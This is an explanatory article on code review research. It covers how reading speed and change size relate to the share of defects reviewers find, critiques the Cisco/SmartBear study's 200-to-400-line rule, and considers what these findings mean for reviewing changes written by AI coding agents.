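# Change size, reading speed and defect detection in the review of AI-generated code

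## What code review is and how its success is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. Most organisations that write software use some form of it. It started in the 1970s as a formal meeting, and today it usually takes place in a web tool, one change at a time, without anyone meeting. Researchers have long reported that reviewers find a smaller share of the faults when they read faster or receive more code at once. That finding matters again because AI systems now write whole changes much faster than people can read them.

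### Changes, pull requests and defects

Programmers who work together keep their code in a repository, a shared store that holds every past version. To alter the program, a programmer prepares a change, also called a diff or a patch: the set of lines to add, alter or remove. A review tool displays those lines with a few unchanged ones around them for context. Here is an invented change to the code of an online shop, with a plus sign in front of each added line:

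```
 def shipping_cost(total):
+    if total > 50:
+        return 0
     return 5
```

The author submits the change with the short description "Orders of $50 or more ship free." On GitHub, a widely used platform for sharing code, the change, its description and the discussion below it form a pull request, so called because the author is asking to have the change pulled into the project's main version. A reviewer reads the lines in the request, may comment on some of them, and then approves the change or asks for a revision. After approval, someone merges the change, making it part of the shared program.

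This change contains a defect, a fault that makes the program behave wrongly. According to the description, shipping is free at $50, but `>` means "more than", so a customer whose order comes to exactly $50 pays $5 for shipping. The program runs without an error message, and a test with orders of $40 and $60 passes. To find the defect, a reviewer has to compare the condition with the description and consider an order of exactly $50. That takes a few seconds in a two-line change, but the same character is much easier to miss among 900 other new lines.

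### From inspection to modern code review

Formal code review came from Michael Fagan, an IBM manager who moved from hardware to software in 1971. In hardware, an error that reached the silicon meant scrapping the parts, so Fagan had assigned engineers to read designs before production, and they found many defects that testing had missed. Fagan (2002) recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* that adapting the idea to software took three and a half years and met with a good deal of ridicule.

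Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes the inspection, a review by four people: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the program's designer, the coder and a tester. Each studies the material alone before they meet. The meeting lasts no more than two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that. A reader, usually the coder, explains the logic to the group, covering every branch at least once. The moderator records the type and severity of each error, but the group doesn't look for solutions during the meeting. The moderator reports within a day and later checks that the author has fixed every error. The inspection forms also had spaces for the lines inspected and the hours spent, which let Fagan publish rates in lines per hour for planning later inspections.

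All this took a lot of time. Fagan estimated that one inspection of operating-system code took 90 to 100 person-hours, from first overview to final check. Meetings were also hard to schedule, and open-source projects could not hold them at all because their contributors live all over the world. They sent patches to a mailing list instead, where anyone interested could reply. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) examined six such projects, including Linux and the Apache web server, and found that the typical change under review was very small. For changes reviewed before acceptance, the median size ranged from 11 to 32 lines, depending on the project.

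Companies then built tools around the same habit. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) defined modern code review as informal, tool-based and in regular use. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google. The median change touched 24 lines, one reviewer was usually enough, and the median review finished in under four hours.

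The lighter process is harder to study because a modern review leaves comments and an approval, rather than the counts of defects, lines and hours that an inspection recorded. Sadowski and colleagues had to work out how long Google's developers spend on review from logs of the developers' actions in the review tool, treating gaps of up to ten minutes as continued work.

### Four measures that can disagree

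Studies of code review use four measures, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (2005) includes all four, under slightly different names, in its guide to the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log their own time and defects.

- *Yield* is the percentage of the defects present in a change that the review finds.
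- *Found density* is the number of defects found per thousand lines of code (kLOC) reviewed.
- *Defects found per hour* is the number of defects found divided by the time spent reviewing.
- *Reading rate* is the number of lines of code (LOC) that one reviewer covers in an hour.

Simple arithmetic connects them:

found density = yield × defects present per kLOC

defects found per hour = found density × reading rate (in kLOC per hour)

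Suppose that two changes, A and B, have 400 lines each. A contains 10 defects and B contains 30. The numbers are invented.

| | Careful reading of A | Quick reading of A | Quick reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Defects found | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Yield | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Found density | 17.5 per kLOC | 7.5 per kLOC | 22.5 per kLOC |
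| Defects found per hour | 3.5 | 6 | 18 |
| Reading rate | 200 LOC per hour | 800 LOC per hour | 800 LOC per hour |

On change A, the quick reader misses seven defects instead of three but still finds more per hour. By the second formula, doubling the reading rate increases the number of defects found per hour unless the yield drops by more than half. A manager who looked only at defects per hour would therefore tell reviewers to read faster. That is sensible if there is far more code than anyone can read, but if change A is about to reach customers, what matters is how many defects are still in it.

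Found density can also mislead because it depends on how many defects the code contains. The quick reading of B has the highest found density in the table because B had more defects to find, but it missed 21 of them. In 1976, Fagan ranked the modules of a program by errors found per kLOC, from 31 at the top to 15 at the bottom, and cautioned that the ranking holds only if the inspections were about equally efficient. The same caution applies to much of the later evidence, including the well-known study at Cisco, which measured found density.

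### Why researchers rarely know the yield

Calculating a yield requires knowing how many defects the change contained before the review, which nobody knows for ordinary code. Fagan, who called the measure "error detection efficiency", used the best available substitute, the number of errors found in review plus the number found later. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a program of 4,439 statements found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use found none. Dividing 38 by 46 gives the 82 percent that Fagan reported. This is an upper limit, because any errors still undiscovered would lower the figure.

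Waiting longer gives a more complete count of defects but delays the result. Course slides by Turk (1997), which follow the software engineer Watts Humphrey, measure yield against all defects found over the life of the system, so the final figure isn't known until the system is retired. Programmers who log every defect get an estimate much sooner. In the logs used in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), code review caught 62 percent of the defects that arose during coding. Those programmers were reviewing their own work, so the figure does not apply directly to review by a colleague.

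Experimenters avoid the problem by seeding defects. They plant a known number of faults in the code and count how many the reviewers find. This gives a true yield for the planted faults, but those may be easier or harder to spot than the faults programmers actually make.

Field studies have neither seeded defects nor complete logs, so they rely on proxies, most often review comments. Rigby and colleagues counted "issues" raised in discussion and acknowledged that these include false alarms and questions. They also pointed out that a reviewer who reads a patch and finds nothing usually writes nothing, so the archive has no record of the reading. A silent approval, meaning a human approval without any written comment, also leaves no record of reading. It may follow ten minutes of careful reading of a clean change or no reading at all.

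Most review comments are not about defects. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from Microsoft reviews by hand and found that 78 of them, or 14 percent, concerned defects, mostly small logic errors like the one in the shipping example. Another 29 percent concerned code improvements, such as clearer wording or the removal of unused lines. Two years later, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported similar proportions at the same company in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. About 15 percent of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half dealt with how easy the code would be to maintain. These figures don't establish what the title claims, because they measure the share of comments that concerned defects, not the share of defects that reviewers found. If the changes contained few defects, reviewers could have caught nearly all of them and still commented mostly on other things.

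Other indirect measures come from what happens after the merge. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, are easy to count because version histories list them. But teams also revert sound code when plans change, and they repair many defects with a small follow-up fix instead. Researchers can also start from a later bug fix and trace the lines it altered back to the change that introduced them. This works for the shipping example, but not when the fault was a missing line, because there is nothing to trace. It also finds more defects in heavily used code simply because more people run into them. Incidents, meaning outages, data leaks and other failures in live use, matter most but are the hardest to analyze statistically, because they are rare and often have several causes.

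Reverts, fixes and incidents measure the defects that remained after review, and their number depends on the author as much as on the reviewer. A low count may mean that the reviewer was thorough or that the code had few defects to begin with.

When AI writes the code, it is also no longer obvious who counts as a reviewer. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared public pull requests by AI systems with those by people. Whether the AI-written ones received more or less independent review depended on whether the developer who had set the AI to work was counted as an independent reviewer or as the author. They also warn that review can appear to involve more effort than it did if researchers don't separate automated comments from human ones.

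### What else review is for

Finding defects is only one reason teams review code. When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, 44 percent gave finding defects as their main motive, and 39 percent gave improving the code. Others named better solutions, learning, and keeping the team aware of changes. Sadowski and colleagues report that an early Google employee introduced review there mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. They also surveyed 44 Google engineers about a recent change each had made. All 44 agreed that review at the company was valuable, and only two mentioned that the comments had found a bug.

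Fagan's inspections had only one aim, finding defects, and Fagan reported from experiments that adding even one more made them significantly worse at it. But the aims of review don't always conflict. The programmers at Microsoft said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and those interviewed named understanding as their main difficulty. Asking why a change exists may therefore help a reviewer notice a defect.

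### When the author is a coding agent

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (an AI system that produces text and code) in a loop with tools. It can open and edit files, run commands and tests, and use the results to decide on the next step, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are examples. Given the request "make orders of $50 or more ship free", an agent would search the repository for the right function, edit it, write and run tests, fix any failures and open a pull request. If it mistakenly gave free shipping only to orders above $50, tests using orders of $40 and $60 would pass despite the defect.

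The person who asked an agent for code may not have read it, which changes the conversation around a review. There are signs of this in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), where comments that seek or offer understanding make up 31 percent of human reviewers' comments on code by people and 17 percent of their comments on code by agents. Agent-written code may need less explaining, or reviewers may ask less because no colleague is there to answer or because they are reading less closely.

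Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can, and that having people check what agents write is a dead end because it neither gives real assurance nor keeps up with the volume. The argument draws on earlier studies, without a new experiment, and Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some of the informal talk through which they share knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues, who built a theory from 3,100 blog articles and forum threads by practitioners, conclude instead that the effect of agents on software depends on the team's expertise and on how it organises its reviews.

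Researchers can test the part of this dispute that is about yield. The questions are what the old findings on size and reading speed predict for agent-written changes, and whether splitting these changes into smaller units helps if reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in them.

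## Reading speed and the share of defects found

The advice to read slowly is as old as formal inspection. For operating-system code, Fagan told planners in 1976 to allow an hour for every 125 lines that an inspector studied alone, and another hour for every 150 lines that the group then covered in its meeting. A simple formula turns such rates into time:

reading hours = lines / reading rate

Each inspector needs 8 hours of preparation and almost 7 hours in the meeting to cover 1,000 lines, a combined reading rate of about 68 lines per hour.

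Fagan offered these numbers for scheduling and did not compare slow inspections with fast ones. The same paper reports that at Aetna, where inspections caught 82 percent of the known errors, the code inspectors prepared at 709 statements per hour and covered 539 per hour in the meeting. This is awkward for anyone who treats the numbers as limits, but Fagan concluded only that inspecting business applications might cost much less than inspecting operating systems. Later guidance turned the rates into limits. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) includes among its rules for effective inspections a maximum of 200 LOC per hour in preparation and 250 in the meeting.

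### Fast and slow inspections in company records

Some companies recorded both the speed of their inspections and the errors found, and their records provide evidence that pace matters. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), a guide that borrows from research on code inspection, collects several of these records. The most detailed is Russell's, published in 1991, which covers very large software projects. The last column here is the product of the first two.

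| Inspection rate (LOC per hour) | Lines in which inspectors found an error | Faulty lines found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

When inspectors read five times as fast, the share of lines with a detected error was 78 percent lower, but they found about six faulty lines an hour at every speed. Perhaps finding errors takes attention, and inspectors can find only about six in an hour, however many lines they read. Each error may also take about ten minutes to discuss and record, which would slow groups down when the code has more errors. If that fully explained the result, inspectors could have found the same share of the errors at all three speeds.

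The guide's other records point the same way, but they too measure defects found per line of code, not the share of defects found. Basili and Perricone reported errors in 1.6 percent of lines at 50 lines of code per hour and in 0.6 percent at 200. Ebenau and Strauss reported that "hasty" inspections found errors in 1.3 percent of lines, while unhurried ones found them in 2.0 percent.

Yields from industry are also available, but comparing them across processes is risky. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organisation whose programmers checked their own code at over 700 LOC per hour and found 14 percent of the defects present. Their colleagues then inspected it at a little over 200 LOC per hour and found 68 percent. Besides the difference in speed, the two checks involved different people and procedures. Such differences make yields vary enormously.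 *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found published values for inspections from 8.5 to 92.7 percent, with a median of 30.

Studies also measure reading rate differently. Inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) covered about 630 lines per hour, partly because the count included blank lines and comments, whereas Fagan's statement counts left out comments. The inspectors also used checklists to focus on certain parts of the code, and they read the rest faster. A fair test of speed therefore needs many reviews from one setting, with the same rules for counting lines and defects.

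### Programmers reviewing their own programs

Participants in Personal Software Process (PSP) courses all write the same series of programs, so the programs differ less in difficulty than the modules of an industrial system do. Participants review their own design and code before compiling, and their logs show each review's yield, the share of the defects present that it found.

Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of PSP data, with 371 and 246 programs, in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). They used regression to estimate how yield changes with review rate when other recorded factors stay constant, and mixed models to allow for differences between developers who each wrote several programs. The review rate remained a significant factor after they accounted for developer ability and other features of the process. Developers who reviewed 200 LOC per hour or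 less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

How much worse did the faster reviewers do? Paulk's dissertation, which used closely related data, gives the average yields on both sides of the limit, for programs in the languages C and C++:

| | Faster than 200 LOC per hour | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews, C | 42% | 52% |
| Code reviews, C++ | 44% | 53% |
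| Design reviews, C | 48% | 67% |
| Design reviews, C++ | 50% | 57% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. In a separate regression for code reviews, Paulk controlled for program size, coding time, and the programmer's ability, which Paulk judged from the defects that testing had revealed in that person's first three programs. Each extra hour of review per kLOC was associated with a yield 2 to 4 percentage points higher. Slowing from 400 to 200 LOC per hour adds two and a half hours per kLOC, which would correspond to a yield 5 to 10 points higher.

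That gain is real but modest, and it is an average over widely scattered results. All four factors together explained only 8 to 10 percent of the variation in code-review yield. Some scatter is inevitable with small programs, because a program with one defect can only give a yield of 0 or 100 percent, and Paulk's data have peaks at both values. Paulk also found that performance declines gradually with reading speed, with no sudden drop. The limit of 200 LOC per hour is therefore a convention, which may be why other sources set different limits, such as the 500 LOC per hour in the summary of the Cisco study on CMCrossroads.

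These results also may not carry over to ordinary code review. The PSP participants were checking small programs they had just written. They knew what the code was for, which a colleague has to work out, but people reviewing their own code also tend to see what they meant to write. The PSP also teaches a particular way of reading. According to *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, reviewers should take one item from a personal checklist, go through the whole program looking only for that, and then repeat this for the next item. A reviewer who covers 200 LOC per hour this way makes several quick passes rather than a single slow one.

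### Preparation effort in industrial reviews

The most useful data on colleagues reviewing each other's work come from the telecommunications company Lucent. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) studied 340 reviews at its Nuremberg site: 145 of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code. They asked whether the number of defects found depended more on the size of the document or on the hours reviewers spent preparing.

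They used path analysis, which starts from a diagram of assumed causes. In this diagram, one arrow ran from size to preparation effort, and size and effort each had an arrow to the number of defects found. Regression then gives each arrow a coefficient, which is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when the cause changes by one standard deviation and any other cause stays fixed. The researchers first took logarithms of all the quantities because they expected each additional hour or page to add less than the one before.

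| | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to defects found | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Size to defects found | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Size to effort | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

In all three kinds of review, preparation effort was more strongly linked to the number of defects found than size was. For code, size had no significant direct link. Effort is the total hours for all reviewers, so a high value can mean more reviewers or more time per reviewer. When the researchers used hours per reviewer instead, the coefficient for code was still 0.52.

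The bottom row matters most for large changes. Size accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in the effort spent preparing for code reviews, whereas it would have largely determined effort if reviewers had kept a constant pace. Reviewers who received more code spent somewhat more time on it, but far less than proportionally more, so they spent less time on each line. The typical pace was already high. The median code review covered 1,450 lines and took 8 person-hours, including the meeting. With the usual three reviewers, each reviewer covered very roughly 540 lines per hour.

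This model's outcome is the number of defects found, including minor ones, and the true number present is unknown. Laitenberger and colleagues also chose the direction of the causal arrows in advance. They acknowledge that a good fit keeps such a model from being rejected but doesn't prove it, since a different model might fit equally well.

### Is slow reading a cause or a symptom?

The difficulty of the code could instead explain both the reading speed and the number of defects found. People read easy code faster, and hard code tends to contain more defects. Reviewers would therefore find more defects per line in slow inspections even if slowing down did not increase the share of defects they found. This objection applies to both Russell's figures and the Nuremberg counts.

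The same habit can bias a comparison of yields in the opposite direction. If defects in easy code are also easier to see, quick reviews of easy code will have high yields, and the benefit of slow reading will look smaller than it is. This may have happened in another data set in Paulk's dissertation, from a long-running project that maintained a highly reliable system. In 162 code inspections there, the fast ones found 72 percent of the defects on average, and those within the recommended rate found 61 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and it gives no support to the rule. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality checks that a weakness in one made little difference.

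Finding defects can also lower the measured reading speed, because dealing with a defect takes time. PSP participants log all their time under the current phase, so the minutes they spend repairing a defect during a code review count as review time. Suppose someone reads a 100-line program in 24 minutes, a rate of 250 LOC per hour, and finds four defects that take two minutes each to fix. The logged time will be 32 minutes, and the rate will be 188 LOC per hour. The repair time alone moves the review from the fast group to the slow group. Controlling for the programmer's ability does not remove this effect.

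An experiment avoids the problem if the researchers decide who reads what, and how. The largest one on working software took place at another Lucent site, where a team was writing a compiler of more than 55,000 lines for the programmers of a telephone switch. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections over 18 months. For each inspection, they randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and whether one team or two would inspect the code. If there were two teams, they also randomly chose whether the author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began. They picked the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

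The experiment could only measure found density, but random assignment should prevent any arrangement from systematically receiving the worst code. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between inspections that happened to be slow or fast. Two reviewers found as many defects per kLOC as four did, and a single reviewer found fewer. Splitting the same number of people into two teams made no difference. Repairs between the two inspections brought no clear gain, and with teams of two they doubled the median wait for the final meeting to 20 working days, so the researchers dropped that arrangement early. Some groups were small (only 13 inspections had four reviewers), so the experiment may have missed some effects. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) summarises company records in which larger teams did better. Weller found that four people caught between 29 and 108 percent more errors than three,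 depending on the inspection rate.

A second paper on the same inspections, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), examined which factors did matter. The size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers together explained about half of the variation in defects found. The number of reviewers and teams added nothing significant. The researchers concluded that better ways of finding defects would help more than rearranging the process further.

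Porter and colleagues kept reading time out of this analysis. Preparation time correlated weakly with the number of defects a reviewer found in preparation (0.26), and meeting length correlated more strongly with the number found in the meeting (0.57). But a reviewer who finds more defects also spends longer, and they could not separate this from any effect of time on the number of defects found. Their experiment let reviewers take as long as they liked rather than assigning a pace, although the organisation generally kept to 300 lines in at most two hours.

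To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to give the same code, with seeded defects, to many reviewers and randomly assign each a time limit. None of the studies above did so. The PSP results come closest, because they measure yield on similar programs and adjust for ability. They suggest that slower reading helps somewhat. The steep falls in the older company records probably overstate the benefit.

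### A simple search model

A small model helps to work out what a speed effect would mean for changes of different sizes. It is an illustration and not a fit to data. Assume that a reader looking at a defective line has a chance of noticing the defect that grows with time: in any very short moment, the chance is a constant c multiplied by the length of the moment. If the reader spends t hours on the line, divided into n moments, the chance of missing the defect in every one of them is (1 − ct/n)ⁿ. As the moments become shorter, this approaches exp(−ct). A person who reads r lines per hour spends 1/r hours on each line, so

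yield = 1 − exp(−c/r)

The constant c is higher for skilled readers and for defects that are easy to see. With c = 240, the yield is about 70 percent at 200 LOC per hour, 45 percent at 400 and 21 percent at 1,000.

This formula does not include the number of lines in the change. A reviewer who reads 200 LOC per hour finds 70 percent of the defects whether the change has 100 lines or 1,000, although the first review takes half an hour and the second takes five hours. In the model, size affects the share of defects found only if a larger change makes people read faster (a higher r) or read worse (a lower c).

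The Nuremberg data suggest that people read larger pieces of code faster. In the extreme case, a reviewer spends one hour on every change, regardless of its size. The reading rate in lines per hour then equals the number of lines in the change, and the share of defects found falls as the change grows. The table assumes 20 defects per 1,000 lines of code.

| Lines in the change | Yield after one hour | Defects found | Defects missed |
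|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 2.8 of 4 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 45% | 3.6 of 8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 21% | 4.3 of 20 | 15.7 |

The reviewer of the largest change finds the most defects but also misses 13 times as many as the reviewer of the smallest change.

The model overstates the gains from reading more slowly and from adding reviewers. In Paulk's regression, slowing from 400 to 200 LOC per hour gained 5 to 10 percentage points, while the model with c = 240 gives 25. One likely reason is that defects are not equally visible. Reviewers spot some at any speed and miss others however long they look because they lack knowledge of the system, so the share found depends less on speed than the model predicts. If reviewers searched independently, two of them at 400 LOC per hour would together find 70 percent of the defects and four would find 91 percent, yet Porter and colleagues saw no difference between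 two and four. They noticed that larger teams dismissed more of the suspected defects in the meeting, possibly including real ones.

An average reading rate can also hide uneven reading. Suppose a reviewer averages 200 LOC per hour by studying half of a change at 111 and skimming the other half at 1,000. If the defects are evenly spread, the model's yield drops from 70 to 55 percent, because the reviewer finds fewer extra defects in the first half than they miss by skimming the second. Uneven reading finds more defects only when the reviewer can tell where they are likely to be.

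It is harder to establish whether people also find a smaller share of the defects in a larger change when they read it at the same number of lines per hour. They may, because Fagan observed that inspectors tire after two hours, which is only enough time for 400 lines at 200 LOC per hour. Breaks might solve this, since Fagan also saw performance recover after a different activity and allowed two such sessions a day. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a 1994 report by Barnard and Price that inspectors found 72 percent more errors when modules were smaller, but notes that experiments had not varied module size systematically. Paulk found no significant relation between module size and yield in a team project of 15 modules, though only two of the modules were long enough for fatigue to be a concern.

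Dividing a change into smaller parts can raise the share of defects found only if the reviewer spends more time in total or the smaller parts are easier to read well. Suppose a reviewer reads a change of 1,000 lines in one hour and finds 21 percent of its defects. If the change is divided into five changes of 200 lines and the reviewer still has one hour for all of them, each gets 12 minutes. The reading rate is still 1,000 lines per hour, and the reviewer still finds 21 percent of the defects. Spending an hour on each part raises the share to 70 percent but takes five hours.

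## The Cisco study and the 200-to-400-line rule

Most advice on pull request size sets a limit of 200 to 400 lines, and most of that advice goes back to one study. SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, ran the study at Cisco and published the results in 2006 in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book it gave away. Jack Ganssle, an embedded systems consultant, recommended the book and noted that it kept the sales talk to the last chapter.

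SmartBear proposed one limit on the size of a change and another on reading speed, and both rest mainly on found density.

### How SmartBear collected the data

The developers worked on MeetingPlace, Cisco's software for audio and video conferences. SmartBear's own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* on AgileConnection, describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers on three continents over ten months. The server that stored the code accepted a change only after a review in Code Collaborator, SmartBear's review tool. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side, clicked on a line to comment, and could log a comment as a defect. The tool automatically recorded the lines of code, the hours spent on review and the logged defects.

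The defect log turned out to be unreliable. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a developer's blog post on the study, SmartBear therefore picked 300 of the reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions. SmartBear defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a reworded comment or a clearer variable name would qualify. Since most review comments at Microsoft did not concern defects in the narrower sense, SmartBear's counts may also consist largely of other improvements.

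This matters for the size rule because a reviewer facing 900 lines may stop commenting on names and wording while still looking for faults that make the program malfunction. The defect count would then drop sharply even if the reviewer missed no more of those faults. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, described the opposite case to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. He said that when reviewers know code is risky, they call out "every little thing", and the defect count goes up.

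The study's most quoted number, 3.2 million lines of code, is harder to interpret. SmartBear presents it as the amount of code reviewed, not the size of the product. The AgileConnection article refers to reviews "of a total of 3.2 million lines", and SmartBear's *Cisco Systems + Collaborator*, a page for prospective customers, has similar wording. But the figure is hard to believe as a count of changed lines. It would mean an average of 1,280 lines per review, over three times what SmartBear calls the absolute maximum, and 64,000 lines per developer, or about 300 every working day for ten months.

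A few very large reviews could account for much of the total. The tool may also have counted whole files, including unchanged lines. If so, the "lines under review" in SmartBear's charts also include unchanged lines, and a 400-line limit on them would not be equivalent to a 400-line limit on a pull request. The published summaries don't settle this. SmartBear removed some of the data before analysing it, so the largest reviews may not have affected the results.

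### What SmartBear reported

Reviewers found 32 defects per kLOC on average. In 61 percent of the sampled reviews they found none, and in the others they found 10 to 130 per kLOC. Defect density was often several times the average in reviews of fewer than 200 lines, but never above 37 per kLOC in reviews of more than 250, according to a passage from the study quoted in *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post about one company's projects. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the most anyone should review at once.

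According to the blog post on the study, reviewers slower than 400 LOC per hour found more defects per line than average. In 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 LOC per hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. SmartBear advised going no faster than 400 to 500 LOC per hour and said that anyone above 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all.

The study also reported that reviewers found defects at a steady pace of about 15 an hour. In 94 percent of reviews, whatever their size, they found fewer than 20 an hour. Reading rates varied widely, even between people reading the same code, and had no clear relationship with the amount of code under review.

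These results are hard to reconcile. Found density equals defects found per hour divided by the reading rate. If neither depends on review size, found density should not either, yet SmartBear reported that it falls steeply as reviews get larger. A chart caption in its white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* describes the density above 400 lines as "almost zero". At 15 defects per hour, a density of 2 defects per kLOC would require a reading rate of 7,500 LOC per hour.

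"Constant" is probably too strong a description of the rate at which reviewers found defects. Most reviewers found none, so their rate was zero, and the fact that most reviews stayed below 20 defects per hour doesn't establish a steady rate of 15. The safest reading is that defects found per hour showed no obvious trend with size, apart from some unusually high values for small reviews.

SmartBear's commercial interest bears most directly on another of its conclusions, that reviews in a tool find as many defects as formal inspections in a fifth of the time. SmartBear acknowledges that nobody at Cisco ran formal inspections for comparison, and it used figures from four earlier studies of other software instead. The size limit is less obviously useful for sales, and its problems come from the measurements.

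### Where the time limit comes from

The third well-known rule is to stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes. In the article on AgileConnection, SmartBear derives it from the other two rules. If reviewers should read no more than 400 lines at once, and no faster than 400 lines per hour, then they should not review for more than an hour.

That inference is wrong because a maximum reading speed sets a minimum review time, not a maximum. A reviewer who reads 400 lines at 200 LOC per hour stays within both limits and takes two hours.

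The rule has better support in the other research SmartBear cited. A chart in *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) plots defects found against time, using data that Dunsmore published in 2000. Reviewers found about one defect every ten minutes at first, and the pace dropped suddenly after about 60 minutes. That initial rate of six an hour is close to what Russell's industrial inspectors found and well below SmartBear's 15, which counts every improvement as a defect.

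Tiredness is the usual explanation for the drop, and it agrees with Fagan's observation that inspectors flag after two hours. But reviewers searching a fixed piece of code also run out of defects they can find. A curve that flattens after an hour could reflect either cause. A tired reviewer should take a break, whereas one who has run out of defects they can find should hand the code to someone with different knowledge.

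### Found density is not yield

People still repeat the white paper's claim that developers who review 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should get "a 70-90% yield". The Cisco study could not have measured that yield, because it recorded only the defects that reviewers found. The white paper defines defect density as the number found, "not how many there are", and gives no derivation for the 70 to 90 percent. Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* nevertheless credits the range to "a study by Cisco".

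SmartBear defended found density as a measure of effectiveness by arguing that if two people review the same code and one finds more defects, that person did the better job. This is right, but the charts compare reviews of different code, where a low density can mean either a poor review or good code.

SmartBear's own data had the same ambiguity. In about 15 percent of the reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer. Reviewers of these changes never found more than 30 defects per kLOC and most often found none. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made reviewers too ready to agree. It then looked through a sample of 300 reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other lines, and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* finds the first explanation more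 convincing and asks how often reviewers found defects in lines with notes, which the study doesn't report.

SmartBear took low defect density as a sign of cleaner code when authors had annotated their changes, but as a sign of worse reviewing when the changes were large. Large changes could also contain fewer defects per line, since many are large because they rename something in hundreds of places, move code between files, or include generated files. In *Code Review Is the New Bottleneck*, del Águila (2026) distinguishes 1,200 lines of generated database code from 1,200 lines of new logic.

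Small changes cause a different problem. A ten-line change with one defect found has a density of 100 per kLOC, and no density between zero and 100 is possible. Suppose reviewers found an average of 32 defects per kLOC in changes of every size, distributed at random. About a quarter of the ten-line changes would have a density of 100 or more, and the rest would have zero. In 500-line changes, reviewers would find about 16 defects, give or take four, so most densities would be between 24 and 40. A chart of density against change size would have tall peaks on the left and none on the right, even though reviewers did equally well at every size.

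Chance alone probably doesn't explain SmartBear's chart, however. Under the same assumptions, roughly a quarter of the changes of 250 to 500 lines would have had defect densities above 37 per kLOC, but none did. Unless the sample contained very few changes of that size, reviewers tended to find fewer defects per line in larger changes. It is unclear whether they missed more defects or had fewer to find.

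### Two ratios that share a line count

Another flaw in comparing found density with reading rate is that both depend on the number of lines. Found density is defects found divided by lines, and reading rate is lines divided by hours. If a change has more lines but not proportionally more defects found or hours spent, its density falls and its reading rate rises. The two will therefore tend to move in opposite directions even if reading speed has no effect on how well people review.

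SmartBear's steady rate of 15 defects an hour shows how strong this is. The last column also assumes that the code contains 60 defects per kLOC, evenly spread, which the study could not check.

| Reading rate (LOC per hour) | Defects found per hour | Found density (per kLOC) | Yield with 60 defects per kLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 50 | 83% |
| 500 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 25% |

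The density of defects found drops by 70 percent from the first row to the last, although the reviewer finds defects at the same pace throughout. The same arithmetic comes close to SmartBear's speed limit of 450 LOC per hour. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour matches the study's average density of 32 per kLOC when reading about 470 LOC per hour. Any faster review falls below that average only because the same number of defects is divided by more lines.

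The 87 percent figure should also be compared with the share of all reviews that were below average. That share was at least 61 percent, because 61 percent of the sampled reviews found nothing. If the densities of the others were spread evenly between 10 and 130, as SmartBear described them, the share was about 68 percent. Fast reviews did worse than that, but by a much smaller margin than the 87 percent figure suggests on its own.

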